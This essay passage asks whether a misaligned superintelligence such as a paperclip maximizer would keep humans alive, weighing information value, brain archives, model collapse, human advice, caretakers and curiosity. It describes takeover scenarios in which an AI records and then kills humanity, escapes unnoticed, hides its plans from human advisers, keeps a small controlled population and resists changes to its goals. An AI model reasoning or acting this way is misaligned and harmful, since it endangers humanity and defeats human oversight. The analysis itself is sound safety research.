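The information wouldn't have to be very valuable to justify keeping the whole planet. If a paperclip weighs one gram, the Earth contains enough matter for about 6 × 10<sup>27</sup> of them, while Arbital's unopposed paperclip maximizer expects 10<sup>55</sup> in total. If studying humans raised that total by one part in 10<sup>27</sup>, the AI would gain 10<sup>28</sup> paperclips, more than it could make out of the Earth.

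But the same arithmetic applies to risks. Free humans might build a second AI that competes with the first, and the chance of this is surely greater than one in 10<sup>27</sup>. The arithmetic also applies to every other way of using the planet to learn about aliens. The AI could study its own history, since it too is an example of what civilisations produce. It could study other animals, design new organisms and watch them evolve, or raise a few humans under controlled conditions. Another century of watching humans would mostly reveal more about a single case, human history. Even if humans remained interesting for ever, that would justify keeping them only if the AI learned more from doing so than from anything else it could do with the same resources, at the same risk.

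### Complexity preservation

*Instrumental Convergence to Complexity Preservation*, a speculative essay on the forum LessWrong, tries to show that nothing else would teach an AI as much. Its argument has four steps:

1. Learning is a form of compression. A mind that learns how the world works replaces a mass of observations with a smaller set of patterns. Better compression means more accurate beliefs, which help with any goal, so every superintelligence wants to improve its compression.
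2. To improve, it needs exposure to complexity that it hasn't yet compressed.
3. Simulations can't supply this. A simulation only unpacks patterns the AI already has, so it learns nothing new from running one.
4. Complexity that isn't simulated is scarce. Most of the universe is empty, stars and gas planets are fairly simple, and human civilisation is the richest known deposit.

On this view, an AI that destroyed humanity would destroy its own training data. The essay describes a hypothetical paperclip maximizer that expects to meet a screwdriver maximizer expanding towards it from elsewhere in the universe. Any pattern in human civilisation might help it win, so it wants to learn all of them. It also wants them unspoiled, so it interferes as little as possible. Once it has secured its own survival, it expands beyond Earth and leaves part of itself behind to observe. It does this so quietly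 that people might never find out it had escaped.

The third step is the weakest. The essay gives chess programs that play against themselves as an example of sterile simulation, but this is how DeepMind's AlphaZero became stronger than any human player, starting with only the rules. The rules of chess already determine which moves are best, so in a strict sense the program received no new information about the game. It still learned a lot, because no mind with limited computing power can know everything that follows from what it knows. An AI planning for a war with a screwdriver maximizer would probably gain a lot from simulated wars.

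Complexity is also a poor measure of usefulness. An exact description of every molecule in a tank of gas would be extremely long, but useless to a paperclip maximizer, which wants information that could change its decisions. Some facts about humans may qualify, but the essay gives no reason to think that most do, or that the supply of useful facts would last.

A reader of the essay raised a different objection, that a flourishing society of happy humans is unlikely to be the best way to arrange molecules to produce surprises. The AI might get more from humans forced to be creative, organisms designed to be complex and obedient, or a carefully built chaotic machine. The author replied that interference would contaminate the data, as when developers train a language model on the output of earlier language models. Experiments on that kind of training have produced a good deal of evidence, but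 it supports keeping records rather than people.

### Recording people instead

The rival policy Arbital proposes is to take human brains apart, archive the information, and then simulate "a much larger variety of agents in a much larger variety of circumstances". The AI would choose the agents and circumstances most likely to reveal something relevant to paperclips. Arbital doesn't estimate the archive's size, but a rough calculation is possible.

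| What the AI records | Approximate size | Hard drives of 30 terabytes |
|---|---|---|
| One human genome, at two bits per base | 750 megabytes | A tiny part of one |
| The text of 150 million books, at one megabyte each | 150 terabytes | 5 |
| One human brain | 10 petabytes | 330 |
| The genomes of 8 billion people | 6 exabytes | 200,000 |
| The brains of 8 billion people | 8 × 10<sup>25</sup> bytes | 2.7 trillion |

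The figure for a brain assumes 10<sup>15</sup> connections between neurons, which is near the top of the usual range, and ten bytes for each. About five of those bytes would identify the neuron at the other end, and the rest would describe the connection's strength and other properties. Nobody knows whether this would be enough to recover a memory or a skill, so the real figure could be much higher.

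With present technology, then, an AI could keep everyone's genome in one large data centre, but not a recording of everyone's brain. The 2.7 trillion drives needed to store the brain recordings, at 0.7 kg each, would weigh about 1.9 billion tonnes, roughly four times as much as the people. The AI also could not make the recordings, since scientists have so far mapped the complete wiring of only very small brains, such as a fruit fly's.

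Better storage would change this. DNA can hold two bits per base, and at that density the archive of brains would weigh about 175 kg. If each brain took a thousand times more data than the table assumes, the archive would weigh about 175 tonnes, still less than a loaded jumbo jet.

The simulations would take more resources than the archive, but perhaps not very much more. A human brain runs on about 20 watts, and one common estimate is that 117 billion people have ever been born. If an AI could simulate a brain equally efficiently, which is far beyond today's computers, it could run that many minds at once on 2.3 terawatts, about an eighth of the power humanity uses now.

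An AI with these technologies would learn more from recordings than from leaving people alone. It could put the same recorded person through a thousand different situations, while a living person goes through only one. Keeping recordings instead of living people would also remove the risk that humans build a rival AI. Arbital's rejection therefore looks right for a superintelligence with mature technology, at least if brain recordings work.

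### What a recording would miss

An AI without brain scanning would have to rely on what people had written down or what it could observe, which leaves out a lot of practical skill. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, the journalist Timothy B. Lee imagines that everyone who works in the semiconductor industry disappears, leaving the machines and textbooks behind. He thinks the rest of humanity could take decades to get the factories running again. Much of what thousands of workers in Taiwan know, such as which settings prevent a particular fault on a particular machine, isn't in any textbook.

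Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the AI evaluation organisation METR, replies that companies have a strong commercial reason to train AI systems on these skills, because chip factories are a bottleneck for the whole AI industry. She adds that a sufficiently capable AI could relearn a lost skill by reading textbooks, doing the job badly at first and improving by trial and error.

Cotra and Lee disagree much more about how long it will take for AIs to become self-sufficient, meaning that they could keep running and growing in number if every human died. Cotra thinks this is more likely than not within ten years. Lee's median is 50 years, with less than a 10% chance within 20 years and a 10% to 20% chance of it never happening. Both are forecasting when AIs will need neither human labour nor human know-how, and Lee's doubts are mainly about robots. AIs could stop needing human know-how sooner. Lee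 expects that, a decade or more before robots can do everything, an AI could run a society by giving instructions through earpieces to people with no special training.

An AI that lacks these skills has a reason, under nearly any goal, to keep the people who have them. Keeping them is therefore a condition-dependent strategy, and it applies only to people whose knowledge the AI still needs.

An archive may be incomplete in ways the AI doesn't notice, which is a harder problem for the rival policy. Perhaps brains store something important in a form the scanner doesn't detect, or a culture depends on habits that nobody recorded. Killing the originals would make the mistake permanent. A cautious AI would therefore want to keep some originals until it had tested its recordings against them, for example by checking whether a simulated person behaves like the living one.

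This seems to be the best reason for an AI with powerful technology to keep living humans, and it applies to almost any goal for which human knowledge has some value. But it wouldn't protect many people. A few thousand, chosen to represent different populations, would be enough for most tests, and frozen tissue might do for some. These people wouldn't have to be free, except perhaps for tests of how free people behave. Most of humanity would already be dead by the time the recordings passed the tests, and the AI would then no longer have this reason to keep the rest alive.

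### Model collapse

*AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, *Nature*, 2024) did much to popularise the claim that AI will always need fresh data from humans. The researchers studied what happens when each generation of a model learns from text written by the previous one.

They further trained OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta, on wikitext2, a collection of Wikipedia articles. They then gave the model passages from the collection and had it write the continuations, which produced an artificial dataset of the same size. They trained the next model on that dataset, continued this way for nine generations, and repeated the experiment five times.

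They measured performance by perplexity on real text. A perplexity of 34 means the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 34 equally likely next words or word fragments. OPT-125m began at 115 and reached 34 after training on the real articles. Performance worsened by 20 to 28 points in later generations that saw no original data, but only slightly when each generation also received a random 10% of that data.

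Given a passage about medieval church architecture, the ninth generation in one example produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours.

Part of the explanation is statistical. Suppose a phrase makes up one in a million of the items in the real data, and each generation learns from a sample of a million items. There is a 37% chance that the phrase won't appear in the sample. If it doesn't, the next model can't learn it, and neither can any later model. Rare items therefore disappear first. In the simplest case, where each model copies the frequencies in its sample exactly, Shumailov and colleagues show that repeating the process for long enough leaves only one item. Real models add further errors, because they can't represent the data perfectly and training doesn't find the best possible fit.

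They concluded that developers need to preserve the original data and keep collecting new data that language models didn't produce, and that records of real human interactions would become more valuable. This is sensible advice for a company that trains its models on data from the internet. It has also encouraged the much broader belief that any AI would need living humans.

Later work undermined that belief by changing one feature of the experiment. Shumailov and colleagues had mostly replaced old data with new. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) found that collapse no longer occurred when the original data stayed in the training set and the synthetic data accumulated beside it. A model trained on such a mixture can still end up worse than one trained only on real data, as *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) points out. But the original data in these experiments is a fixed archive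 that nobody has to keep adding to.

Researchers still disagree about how much real data a model needs. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026), a thesis, proves that a simple statistical model collapses when synthetic data replaces all the real data, but argues that keeping even 1% real data changes this result. But *Quantifying Error Propagation and Model Collapse in Diffusion Models* (2026) reports experiments in which the output of diffusion models, often used to generate images, drifted steadily away from the real data even when fresh real samples made up 10% of each round. *Preventing Model Collapse* (2026) argues that small fixed shares of real data aren't enough and that models need more human data than earlier work implied.

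Some of this disagreement comes from the word "collapse". *Position: Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think* (2025) found eight definitions in the literature, some of which conflict. As *Context Collapse* (2026) explains, under one definition a model collapses if its errors grow without limit, under another if its output loses all variety, and under a third if extra data improves it more slowly than usual. A model that keeps some real data could easily avoid the first two and still count as collapsed under the third. Even so, the broad picture in 2026 is fairly stable. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (Xie and Hu, 2026) describes collapse as inevitable when models train only on synthetic data, and lists keeping enough real data among the main remedies.

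These studies don't show that an AI needs living people. In them, "real data" means samples from whatever the model is supposed to imitate. A model of human language needs human language, which a large enough archive can supply as long as language doesn't change. An AI designing a better paperclip factory needs data about metals and machines, which it can get by measuring them.

It can also check its own work. *SynthSentry* (2026) notes that models can keep improving on synthetic data when something verifies the results, and the AI can do this by measuring whether a factory produces more paperclips. Fresh human data matters most to an AI that wants to predict or persuade living humans, and it would no longer need the data for that if there were no humans left.

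### Human advice

An archive can't contain a discovery that nobody has made yet. People might one day have an idea about paperclips that would never occur to the AI, and this seems more likely the more their minds differ from its own.

*Will AI find us useful to keep around?*, another page of the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, replies that a superintelligence could get more varied advice by designing many different AI minds, which would also use less energy than humans. It cites chess, where a human and an AI playing together beat a human alone but lose to an AI alone, and medicine, where doctors with an AI's help often diagnose less accurately than the AI alone.

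A much larger body of evidence supports these examples. In 2024 Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone published a preregistered meta-analysis of 106 experiments with 370 measured effects. They compared human-AI combinations with the human alone and with whichever of the two did better alone. The second comparison is a small version of the rival-policy test.

Hedges' *g* is the difference between two average scores divided by the typical spread of the scores. On this measure, the human-AI combinations scored 0.64 higher than humans alone but 0.23 lower than the better of the human or the AI alone. *From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (2026) gives an example in which the AI alone was right 73% of the time, the human alone 55% and the two together 69%.

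Those experiments mostly used older kinds of AI. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) repeated their analysis for generative AI, using AI agents to find the papers and extract the data. It covers 1,955 effects from 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier set.

| | 2024 analysis | 2026 analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Combination compared with human alone | +0.64 | +0.53 |
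| Combination compared with the better of the two | −0.23 | −0.35 |

Only 171 of the 1,955 effects come from experiments that also tested the AI alone, so the second row rests on much less evidence than the first. The results also vary greatly between experiments. Combinations did better when humans and AI divided the work, but Vaccaro and colleagues treat this finding as exploratory. They checked only 30 papers by hand at each stage of the automated process. Even so, two nearly separate sets of studies, on different generations of AI, show the same pattern.

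These averages are weaker evidence than they look about what an AI would choose, though, because in many of the experiments a person sees the AI's suggestion and then makes the decision, and part of the loss comes from people not knowing when to trust it. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025), a re-analysis of the earlier data, found tentative signs that combinations do better when people learn afterwards whether they were right. When the AI explained its advice, the combination did better than either the person or the AI alone if people got this feedback, but worse than the better of the two if they didn't.

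An AI that kept humans as advisers would make the decisions itself. It could ignore bad advice, so it would lose only the time and resources spent getting it. Whether advice is worth getting depends on how often it should change the AI's mind.

If a question has two possible answers, and the AI and the human have the accuracies from the example above and make mistakes independently, the AI is still right 69% of the time when they disagree. It should therefore always follow its own judgment, so it gains nothing from a single adviser of this kind. But if many people answer independently, five more votes against the AI than for it are just enough to make it switch. If the AI were right 99% of the time, the margin would have to be 23 votes. Many weak advisers can thus be useful to a much stronger AI, and a margin of 23 is small when billions of people are available.

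The case for keeping humans for what they know depends on their opinions being independent of each other and of the AI's. People read the same books and share the same blind spots, so a thousand of them may provide only a handful of independent opinions. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) warns that an AI and a human can also make the same mistakes, because both rely on the same literature, datasets and conventional assumptions. An AI trained on human writing would be especially likely to have this problem. It might get a more independent opinion by building a system trained without any human writing.

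The advisers would also need to be honest. People who knew that the AI planned to turn their planet into paperclips would have a strong reason to give it bad advice about paperclips. The AI could reward them for good answers or hide its plan, but either would make consulting them take more resources.

For most goals, keeping humans for their ideas would therefore be an AI's best policy only if human judgment were accurate enough to matter, independent of the AI's, honestly given, and hard to reproduce in a machine. These conditions could well hold for an early AI that is good at some things and unreliable at others. It is hard to see how human judgment could remain hard to reproduce for an AI that understands minds well enough to design them.

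### Humans as caretakers

A backup is useful if it still works when the main system has failed, even if it performs poorly. A writer using the name A. Nobody, who otherwise expects AI to wipe out humanity, sees serving as a backup as the one realistic way for people to survive under a superintelligence devoted to a single task. A severe solar flare, an electromagnetic pulse or a fault that spread through the whole system might disable the AI's machines and the robots meant to repair them, but people could still walk into a power station and improvise.

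Here is an example, with invented numbers, of when this would be worthwhile. Suppose the AI has so many mechanical backups that only an event affecting all of them at once could destroy it, and that such an event has a one in 10,000 chance of happening per century. Adding another backup of the same type would not reduce this risk, because the event would destroy that one too. If human caretakers could restore the AI nine times out of ten, they would cut the risk to one in 100,000.

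But the caretakers might destroy the AI themselves. In this example, it gains from keeping them only if the chance of that is less than nine in 100,000 per century. According to A. Nobody, the AI would reduce this danger by keeping the population small, closely watched and comfortable, with no knowledge of any other way to live. It would have to control how many children they had, which the essay regards as the most likely cause of a revolt. People who depended on the AI for everything would want to repair it, whereas free people might welcome its failure. Free people might eventually build another AI, but it would probably have a different goal, so it would not serve as a backup for the first.

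A backup needs to fail for different reasons from the main system, but the AI could also achieve this without humans. It could keep shielded machines buried and switched off, use simple mechanical devices that a pulse doesn't affect, or design organisms that are easier to manage than people. Once it had copies around other stars, no solar flare could reach them all. A. Nobody concedes that an AI could almost certainly build something better than human caretakers, and that it might consider even a tiny risk from humans too high.

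Most AIs would still have reason to want human caretakers while all their hardware is on Earth, much of it is of similar design, and humans are the only general-purpose repair system that doesn't depend on that hardware. Today's AI systems are in that position. An AI leaves that position when it has machines that can restart it and are unlikely to fail at the same time as the rest of its hardware, which could happen long before it reaches another star. An AI that kept humans for this purpose would need only enough of them to do the repairs.

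## Curiosity and the search for variety

An AI might want to keep people around because it enjoyed finding out what they would do next, even if they had nothing useful to teach it. Arbital's second rejected candidate is similar, an AI that explores many kinds of conscious existence and experience to satisfy its curiosity. An agent can learn because learning helps it, without caring about discovery for its own sake. The candidate looks plausible because every capable agent has to learn, and many of the most intelligent animals are very curious.

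### What information is worth

Suppose a paperclip maximizer has to choose how to run a factory for a day. Method A always yields 60 boxes of paperclips. Method B is new, and the AI thinks it has a 30% chance of yielding 100 boxes and a 70% chance of yielding 20. B's expected yield is 0.3 × 100 + 0.7 × 20 = 44 boxes, so if the AI has to choose now, it chooses A.

A perfect test of B would change this. Three times in ten, the AI would learn that B yields 100 and use it. The rest of the time, it would use A and get 60. Its expected yield would be 0.3 × 100 + 0.7 × 60 = 72 boxes, so the test is worth 72 − 60 = 12 boxes, and the AI should run it if it costs less than that. In general, the value of information is the expected result of choosing after learning minus the expected result of choosing now:

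$$\text{VoI} = \mathbb{E}_x\Big[\max_a\, \mathbb{E}[\,U \mid a, x\,]\Big] - \max_a\, \mathbb{E}[\,U \mid a\,]$$

Here *a* is an action, *x* is what the agent might learn, and *U* is its utility function.

A fact that changes no choice is worth nothing by this measure. If B could yield only 20 or 50 boxes, the AI would use A whatever the test showed. The AI would still learn something new from the test, but it would have no reason to run it.

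Animals often want information even when they can't use it. In *Midbrain Dopamine Neurons Signal Preference for Advance Information about Upcoming Rewards* (2009), Ethan Bromberg-Martin and Okihide Hikosaka let thirsty monkeys choose between two targets. One led to a cue that indicated whether a large or a small drink was coming, and the other led to an uninformative cue. The monkeys soon picked the informative target nearly every time, although their choice had no effect on the drink. A pure paperclip maximizer in their place would have been indifferent between the two targets.

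Arbital counts learning high-value facts as a convergent strategy. This seems right, since almost any goal depends on some facts that are worth the effort of finding out. But the facts differ from goal to goal. The paperclip maximizer would spend resources on a survey of iron deposits, while an AI that wanted to keep a button pressed might care more about how fast the button's casing corrodes. Neither has an obvious reason to spend resources on a new kind of music.

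### Why exploration tends to end

Often the only way to test a method is to use it. An agent then has to divide its time between exploration (trying options whose results it doesn't know) and exploitation (using the best option it has found so far).

In the factory example, trying B for a day produces an average of 16 fewer boxes than using A, because B's expected yield is 44 and A's is 60. Afterwards the AI knows which method is better, and this knowledge adds an average of 12 boxes a day. If the factory runs for only two days, the AI loses 4 boxes on average by trying B. If it runs for three days, the AI gains 8, and over a thousand days it gains nearly 12,000.

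Exploration is therefore worth most at the start, when the AI has the most time left to use the results. Arbital similarly argues that an agent that is going to think about technology at all should do so early, so that it can use each invention more often. Exploration for a fixed goal also tends to stop. Once the AI has tried B, it has no reason to test it again. A thousand untried methods would keep it busy for longer, but eventually the likely improvement from one more trial would be too small to be worth the effort.

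Yudkowsky and Soares describe an extreme case in *Curiosity Isn't Convergent*, another page of their book's online supplement. They imagine a superintelligence that wants to eat as much tasty cheesecake as possible but can't work out in advance which recipe is best. If it had a billion galaxies, it might spend its first million years using up one of them on experiments, never making the same cheesecake twice. Once further improvements became negligible, it would turn all the other galaxies into the best cheesecake it had found and eat that for the rest of time.

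A person would find this unbearably boring. Boredom pushes people to change what they are doing even when nothing better is available. The cheesecake eater would know that humans felt this way, but it wouldn't think anything was wrong with its own life. Its experiments would have produced a huge variety of cheesecakes for a while, but it would have had no reason to explore anything as remote from its goal as friendship or poetry.

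Theoretical work supports the claim that exploration can end. AIXI is a mathematical model of an agent that maximises expected reward with unlimited computing power. Laurent Orseau's *Optimality Issues of Universal Greedy Agents with Static Priors* (2010) shows that AIXI can stop exploring for good even though a better option remains untried. This needn't be a mistake given AIXI's beliefs, since it expects further exploration to lose more reward than it brings in.

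### Worlds that keep changing

The factory example assumes that B never changes. Suppose instead that the AI has tried B and got 20 boxes, but that new materials give B a 1% chance each month of improving to 100. Trying B again loses 40 boxes if it hasn't improved, and gains 40 boxes a day from then on if it has. With 1,000 days left, trying it once after a month gains about 400 boxes on average and loses about 40. If the methods kept getting better and worse, the AI would keep testing them.

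Rivals would have a similar effect, since an opponent can invent new strategies for as long as the contest lasts. A very large space of possibilities could also keep an agent exploring. If the AI could only ever sample a tiny fraction of the possible factory designs, and a much better one might always turn up, it might reasonably keep looking until its resources ran out. The cheesecake example assumes that improvements become negligible after one galaxy's worth of experiments, and nobody knows whether that is true of more complicated goals.

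An unsolved problem is worth a paperclip maximizer's time only if the answer would probably lead to more paperclips. Some people argue that the AI would always have interesting work to do, because mathematics contains an endless supply of problems that no single procedure can solve. But the AI might find a way round such a problem or never meet a case in which it mattered.

So exploration may well continue for as long as the world keeps changing. This would make some exploration a convergent strategy for longer than the cheesecake example suggests, but it would still be aimed at the agent's goal, just as a company can keep testing new drugs without becoming interested in unrelated subjects.

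### Would an AI give itself curiosity?

An AI that began without curiosity might see that curiosity is useful and add it to itself. Yudkowsky and Soares take this argument seriously. Knowledge often turns out to be valuable in ways nobody could have foreseen. Someone who digs up an odd patch of dirt just to see what is there may find buried treasure, and an agent that never investigated anything without a definite reason might miss a fact it needed to survive.

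They reply that the argument considers only two kinds of mind, one that enjoys discovery and one that has no interest in learning. An AI would also find the treasure if it noticed that past investigations had often proved useful for unexpected reasons and set aside some resources for more of them. It might always investigate a strange squawking noise, investigate discoloured ground only when this took little effort, and revise these rules as the results came in.

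An AI without human curiosity might even judge what is worth knowing better than a curious person does. Human curiosity evolved long before science and is often a poor guide. People have enjoyed the story that Thor throws lightning bolts, but students find the mathematics of lightning dull, even though it is far more useful. Curiosity also leads people to spend hours on useless puzzles.

The prospect of pleasure gives the AI no further reason to change. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine an AI that wants only to fill the universe with titanium cubes. It can correctly predict that if it made itself capable of happiness, it would be glad and would never want to go back. But it can also predict that it would then spend resources on being happy instead of on making cubes. It judges the change by how many cubes would result, so it declines, for the same reason agents generally resist changes to their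 goals. Likewise, opening car doors is useful to people who want to drive somewhere, but few of them would take a drug that made them feel delighted whenever they opened one. The drug wouldn't help them get where they were going, and they might spend their time opening and closing doors instead.

This argument seems convincing for an AI that already estimates the value of information well and has some other final goal, but real systems may not start out that way.

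### Shortcuts for limited agents

The formula for the value of information is simple but hard to apply, because the agent has to consider everything it might observe, what it would do in each case, what it might observe after that, and so on. In *The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes* (1987), Christos Papadimitriou and John Tsitsiklis showed that planning in a world the agent can only partly observe belongs to a class of problems with no known efficient general method. Every real agent therefore needs shortcuts, and a built-in liking for the unfamiliar is one of them.

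Jonathan Sorg, Satinder Singh and Richard Lewis (2010) examined this possibility in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*. They distinguished the designer's goal from the reward the designer gives the agent. An agent with no limits on its planning does best if the two are the same. But an agent that can plan only a few steps ahead may achieve more of the designer's goal if it is also rewarded for something else, such as visiting places it hasn't been to recently. This could plausibly explain why evolution produced curious animals.

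Researchers have put the idea to extensive use in reinforcement learning, a method of training AI systems by rewarding them for success. Ordinary rewards work badly when success is rare. In the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, for example, the player has to avoid several dangers and collect a key before scoring any points, and an early system that mastered many other Atari games scored zero. One remedy is to add a curiosity bonus, so that the system receives

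$$r_{\text{total}} = r_{\text{task}} + \beta\, r_{\text{novelty}},$$

where β sets how much novelty counts compared with the task itself.

Deepak Pathak and colleagues (2017), in *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction*, had a system predict the result of each of its actions and based the bonus on how wrong the prediction was. The system thus gained most from situations it didn't yet understand. Yuri Burda and colleagues (2018), in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, tested this approach in 54 games and other simulated environments with no task reward, and the systems often made good progress anyway. In many games they learned to avoid dying, even though survival wasn't directly rewarded, because death sent them back to the beginning, which they could already predict.

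The same researchers also showed how this kind of curiosity can go wrong. They put a television in a simulated maze and gave the system an action that switched the television to a random channel. Since the system could never predict the next picture, it could keep collecting the bonus by changing channels. With the television there, it took much longer to learn to reach the end of the maze, though it sometimes succeeded with enough training. Researchers call this the noisy TV problem.

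One way to reduce the problem is to choose a prediction task with a fixed answer. In *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (2018), Burda and colleagues based the bonus on how badly the system predicted the output of a second network that never changed. The error was large for unfamiliar scenes and shrank as they became familiar. This system averaged about 8,150 points on *Montezuma's Revenge*, compared with about 4,750 for an average human player. In *Curious Model-Building Control Systems* (1991), Jürgen Schmidhuber had proposed rewarding improvement in the predictions instead of error. Random noise then stops producing reward, because the system can't keep getting better at predicting it.

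Developers now use curiosity bonuses with language models too. In *Curiosity-driven Red-teaming for Large Language Models*, Zhang-Wei Hong and colleagues (2024) trained one model to find prompts that made another produce harmful text. Without a bonus, the first model tends to repeat the few prompts that work, so they also rewarded it for finding new ones. In *CDE*, Runpeng Dai and colleagues (2025) used a bonus to stop models from settling too early on one way of solving mathematical problems. They rewarded answers to which the model had assigned a low probability, and cases in which its estimates of future success differed. This improved results on a difficult mathematics competition by about 3 percentage points.

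These results show that curiosity is useful to agents that can't calculate what is worth exploring, but not that a more capable AI would adopt it as a final goal. In most of these systems, the developers used the bonus as a means to success at a task, and an AI could do the same. A superintelligent paperclip maximizer might well give small exploring robots a desire for novelty, if that were the most efficient way to run them, without acquiring that desire itself.

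### When training turns a means into an end

Training might turn a means into an end for an AI, as evolution did with human curiosity. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Lauro Langosco and colleagues (2022) trained a system to open chests in a maze, where each chest needed a key. Keys were scarce during training, so collecting every key was a good policy. In test mazes with more keys than chests, the system went on collecting keys it had no use for. The experiment used a simple game and doesn't show whether the system "wanted" keys in any deeper sense.

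A curiosity bonus could have the same effect. A system that receives one during training may learn a useful habit of exploring, a general liking for new things, or only skills that it keeps using after the bonus ends. To tell which, its developers would need evidence of how it behaves when exploration no longer helps with anything else.

Yudkowsky and Soares accept that language models might acquire some instrumental strategies as final values, as humans did. They add that an AI with a basic curiosity drive might well replace it with a more efficient calculation. But their titanium-cube argument also works in the other direction. An AI that values discovery for its own sake would lose something, by its own standards, if it replaced its curiosity with a calculation that pursued only useful facts. It would have reason to replace the drive only if it regarded curiosity as a clumsy way of getting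 something else. Yudkowsky and Soares make an exception of this kind in a note, saying that the pressure towards efficiency applies to AIs that don't otherwise prefer to explore in an emotional way.

Whether an AI values curiosity for its own sake thus depends on its particular goals, but if developers find that curious systems learn better, many advanced AIs could end up with some form of it. Yudkowsky and Soares expect it would probably be quite unlike the human emotion, because different training produces different habits. An AI trained mostly on programming problems might be fascinated by odd patterns of memory use and indifferent to people.

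### Agents that want only knowledge

*Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents for Stochastic Environments* (Orseau, Tor Lattimore and Marcus Hutter, 2013) defines an agent whose only final goal is knowledge. The agent begins with a list of theories about how the world works and a probability for each. It then chooses the actions that it expects to change these probabilities the most, measured in bits. If two theories are equally likely and an experiment will decide between them, the experiment is worth one bit. Flipping a coin that it already knows is fair is worth nothing, even though the agent can't predict the result, because no theory becomes more or less likely. This agent would ignore the noisy television once it was sure that the channels were random.

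Orseau and colleagues proved that their agent eventually learns to predict even the results of actions it doesn't take. They also showed that it avoids traps it could never get out of, since it would learn less there. In an earlier paper, *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), Mark Ring and Orseau compared a knowledge-seeking agent with three other kinds of ideal agent and gave each the power to alter its own inputs. A reward-seeking agent can use this power to show itself as much reward as it likes. Only the knowledge-seeker behaved entirely as intended, because it would learn nothing about the world from inputs it had made up.

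This explains some of the appeal of curiosity as a goal for an AI. But a knowledge-seeking agent has no more concern for people than a paperclip maximizer does. It would have the usual reasons to stay running and gather resources, because building particle accelerators and telescopes takes matter and energy. It could learn from people by talking to them, but it could also learn by infecting them with diseases.

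The agent's interest in any one subject also might not last. If it began with ten equally likely theories of human behaviour, learning which one was right would give it about 3.3 bits of information. After that, watching people for another thousand years would add nothing. It would need new theories to test, and it might find more of them by studying something else.

The knowledge-seeker avoids traps because it can foresee that they would end its research. An agent that insisted on trying everything would do worse. In *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, Michael Cohen, Elliot Catt and Hutter (2021) consider agents that are guaranteed to end up performing as well as possible in any computable environment. Such an agent can never be sure that an untried course of action wouldn't be better, so it has to keep exploring for ever. They prove that if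 no strategy can secure rewards that approach the maximum, the agent will eventually be destroyed or incapacitated with probability 1.

If an agent keeps trying something that has a one in 1,000 chance of destroying it each time, its chance of surviving 5,000 attempts is about 0.7%. Many earlier results in reinforcement learning avoid this problem by assuming that an agent can recover from any mistake, which is true in most video games but not in power stations. Cohen and colleagues instead propose an agent that explores by handing control to a human mentor, and does so more often when it expects to learn more.

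The theorem concerns agents that seek reward, so it doesn't rule out an AI that values curiosity for its own sake. But it counts against thorough exploration as a convergent strategy. If some mistakes are permanent, an agent should leave some things untried under almost any goal that requires it to keep working.

### Musk's curious AI

Elon Musk made the best-known claim about curiosity and human survival in an April 2023 television interview about his plan for a "TruthGPT". He said that an AI that cared about understanding the universe would be unlikely to annihilate humans "because we are an interesting part of the universe" (PC Gamer, *Elon Musk says his TruthGPT AI is 'unlikely to annihilate' humanity*). According to The Decoder (2023), he compared this with the way humans respect chimpanzees and wouldn't exterminate them.

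That July, he repeated the argument when he presented his company xAI, whose stated aim was to understand the true nature of the universe. Dezeen, citing Reuters, reported that he proposed making an AI curious instead of programming it with morality. He expected such an AI to favour people because humanity is "much more interesting than not-humanity".

Musk gave a fuller version in February 2026, in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He argued that an AI has to exist and be curious to understand the universe, and that a curious AI will want to see how humanity develops. He said Mars was boring compared with Earth because it is mostly rocks. Patel asked whether humans were the most interesting thing an AI could make out of the same atoms. Musk answered that eliminating humanity would free only enough resources for a tiny increase in the number of robots. He said the extra robots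 would be copies of existing ones, while the information associated with humanity would be lost.

In a conversation with the biographer Walter Isaacson, recorded in August 2026 and broadcast in October, Musk again said that an AI curious about life and the universe might prefer to see humanity continue to develop and settle other planets. The Chinese technology outlet 快科技, in *马斯克发出惊人预言* (2026), reports that he mentioned chimpanzees here too, but mainly to make a point about control. Musk thinks that humans will be unable to command a far more intelligent AI, just as chimpanzees can't command us, and that the AI may have little interest in ruling over people. IBTimes UK, in *Elon Musk Fears Losing Kids and His Mind Most* (2026), reports that he gave a different reason for keeping humans in an interview released that December. He said that people are resilient, so they could serve as a safeguard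 if digital intelligence proved unreliable. This argument doesn't require the AI to be curious.

Musk wants developers to build an AI that is curious about people, and he told Patel that the result is a matter of probabilities. He doesn't claim that every AI will have this curiosity, so the argument that curiosity isn't convergent doesn't refute him. His proposal depends on whether developers can give an AI this goal and on what an AI with that goal would do.

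Schmidhuber, whose work on artificial curiosity goes back to 1990, has a similar but less reassuring view. In *Formal Theory of Creativity, Fun, and Intrinsic Motivation* (2010), he proposes that things are interesting when they let an observer find new patterns and so describe its experience more briefly. Something fully understood is boring, and so is random noise. He has said in interviews that highly intelligent AIs will be fascinated by their origins in life and human civilisation, but only until they understand these well. After that, he expects them to be more interested in one another.

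### What interest in humans would lead to

Yudkowsky and Soares reply to claims of this kind in *Won't AI find us fascinating or historically important?*, also in their online supplement. They argue that even if an AI had a drive towards what is interesting and humans partly satisfied it, other uses of the same matter and energy would satisfy it far better. A superintelligence that wanted interesting minds to study could build them. This argument applies the rival-policy test to fascination, and how humans fare depends on exactly what the AI finds interesting.

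| What the AI values | What would satisfy it best | What this means for humans |
|---|---|---|
| Being surprised | Random noise | A television between channels is harder to predict than a person |
| Getting better at predicting | Puzzles that are neither too easy nor too hard | People become boring as the AI learns to predict them |
| Discovering how things work | Experiments that decide between theories | People are worth testing, but not necessarily worth leaving alone |
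| Variety | As many different things as possible | People are a few entries in a very long list |

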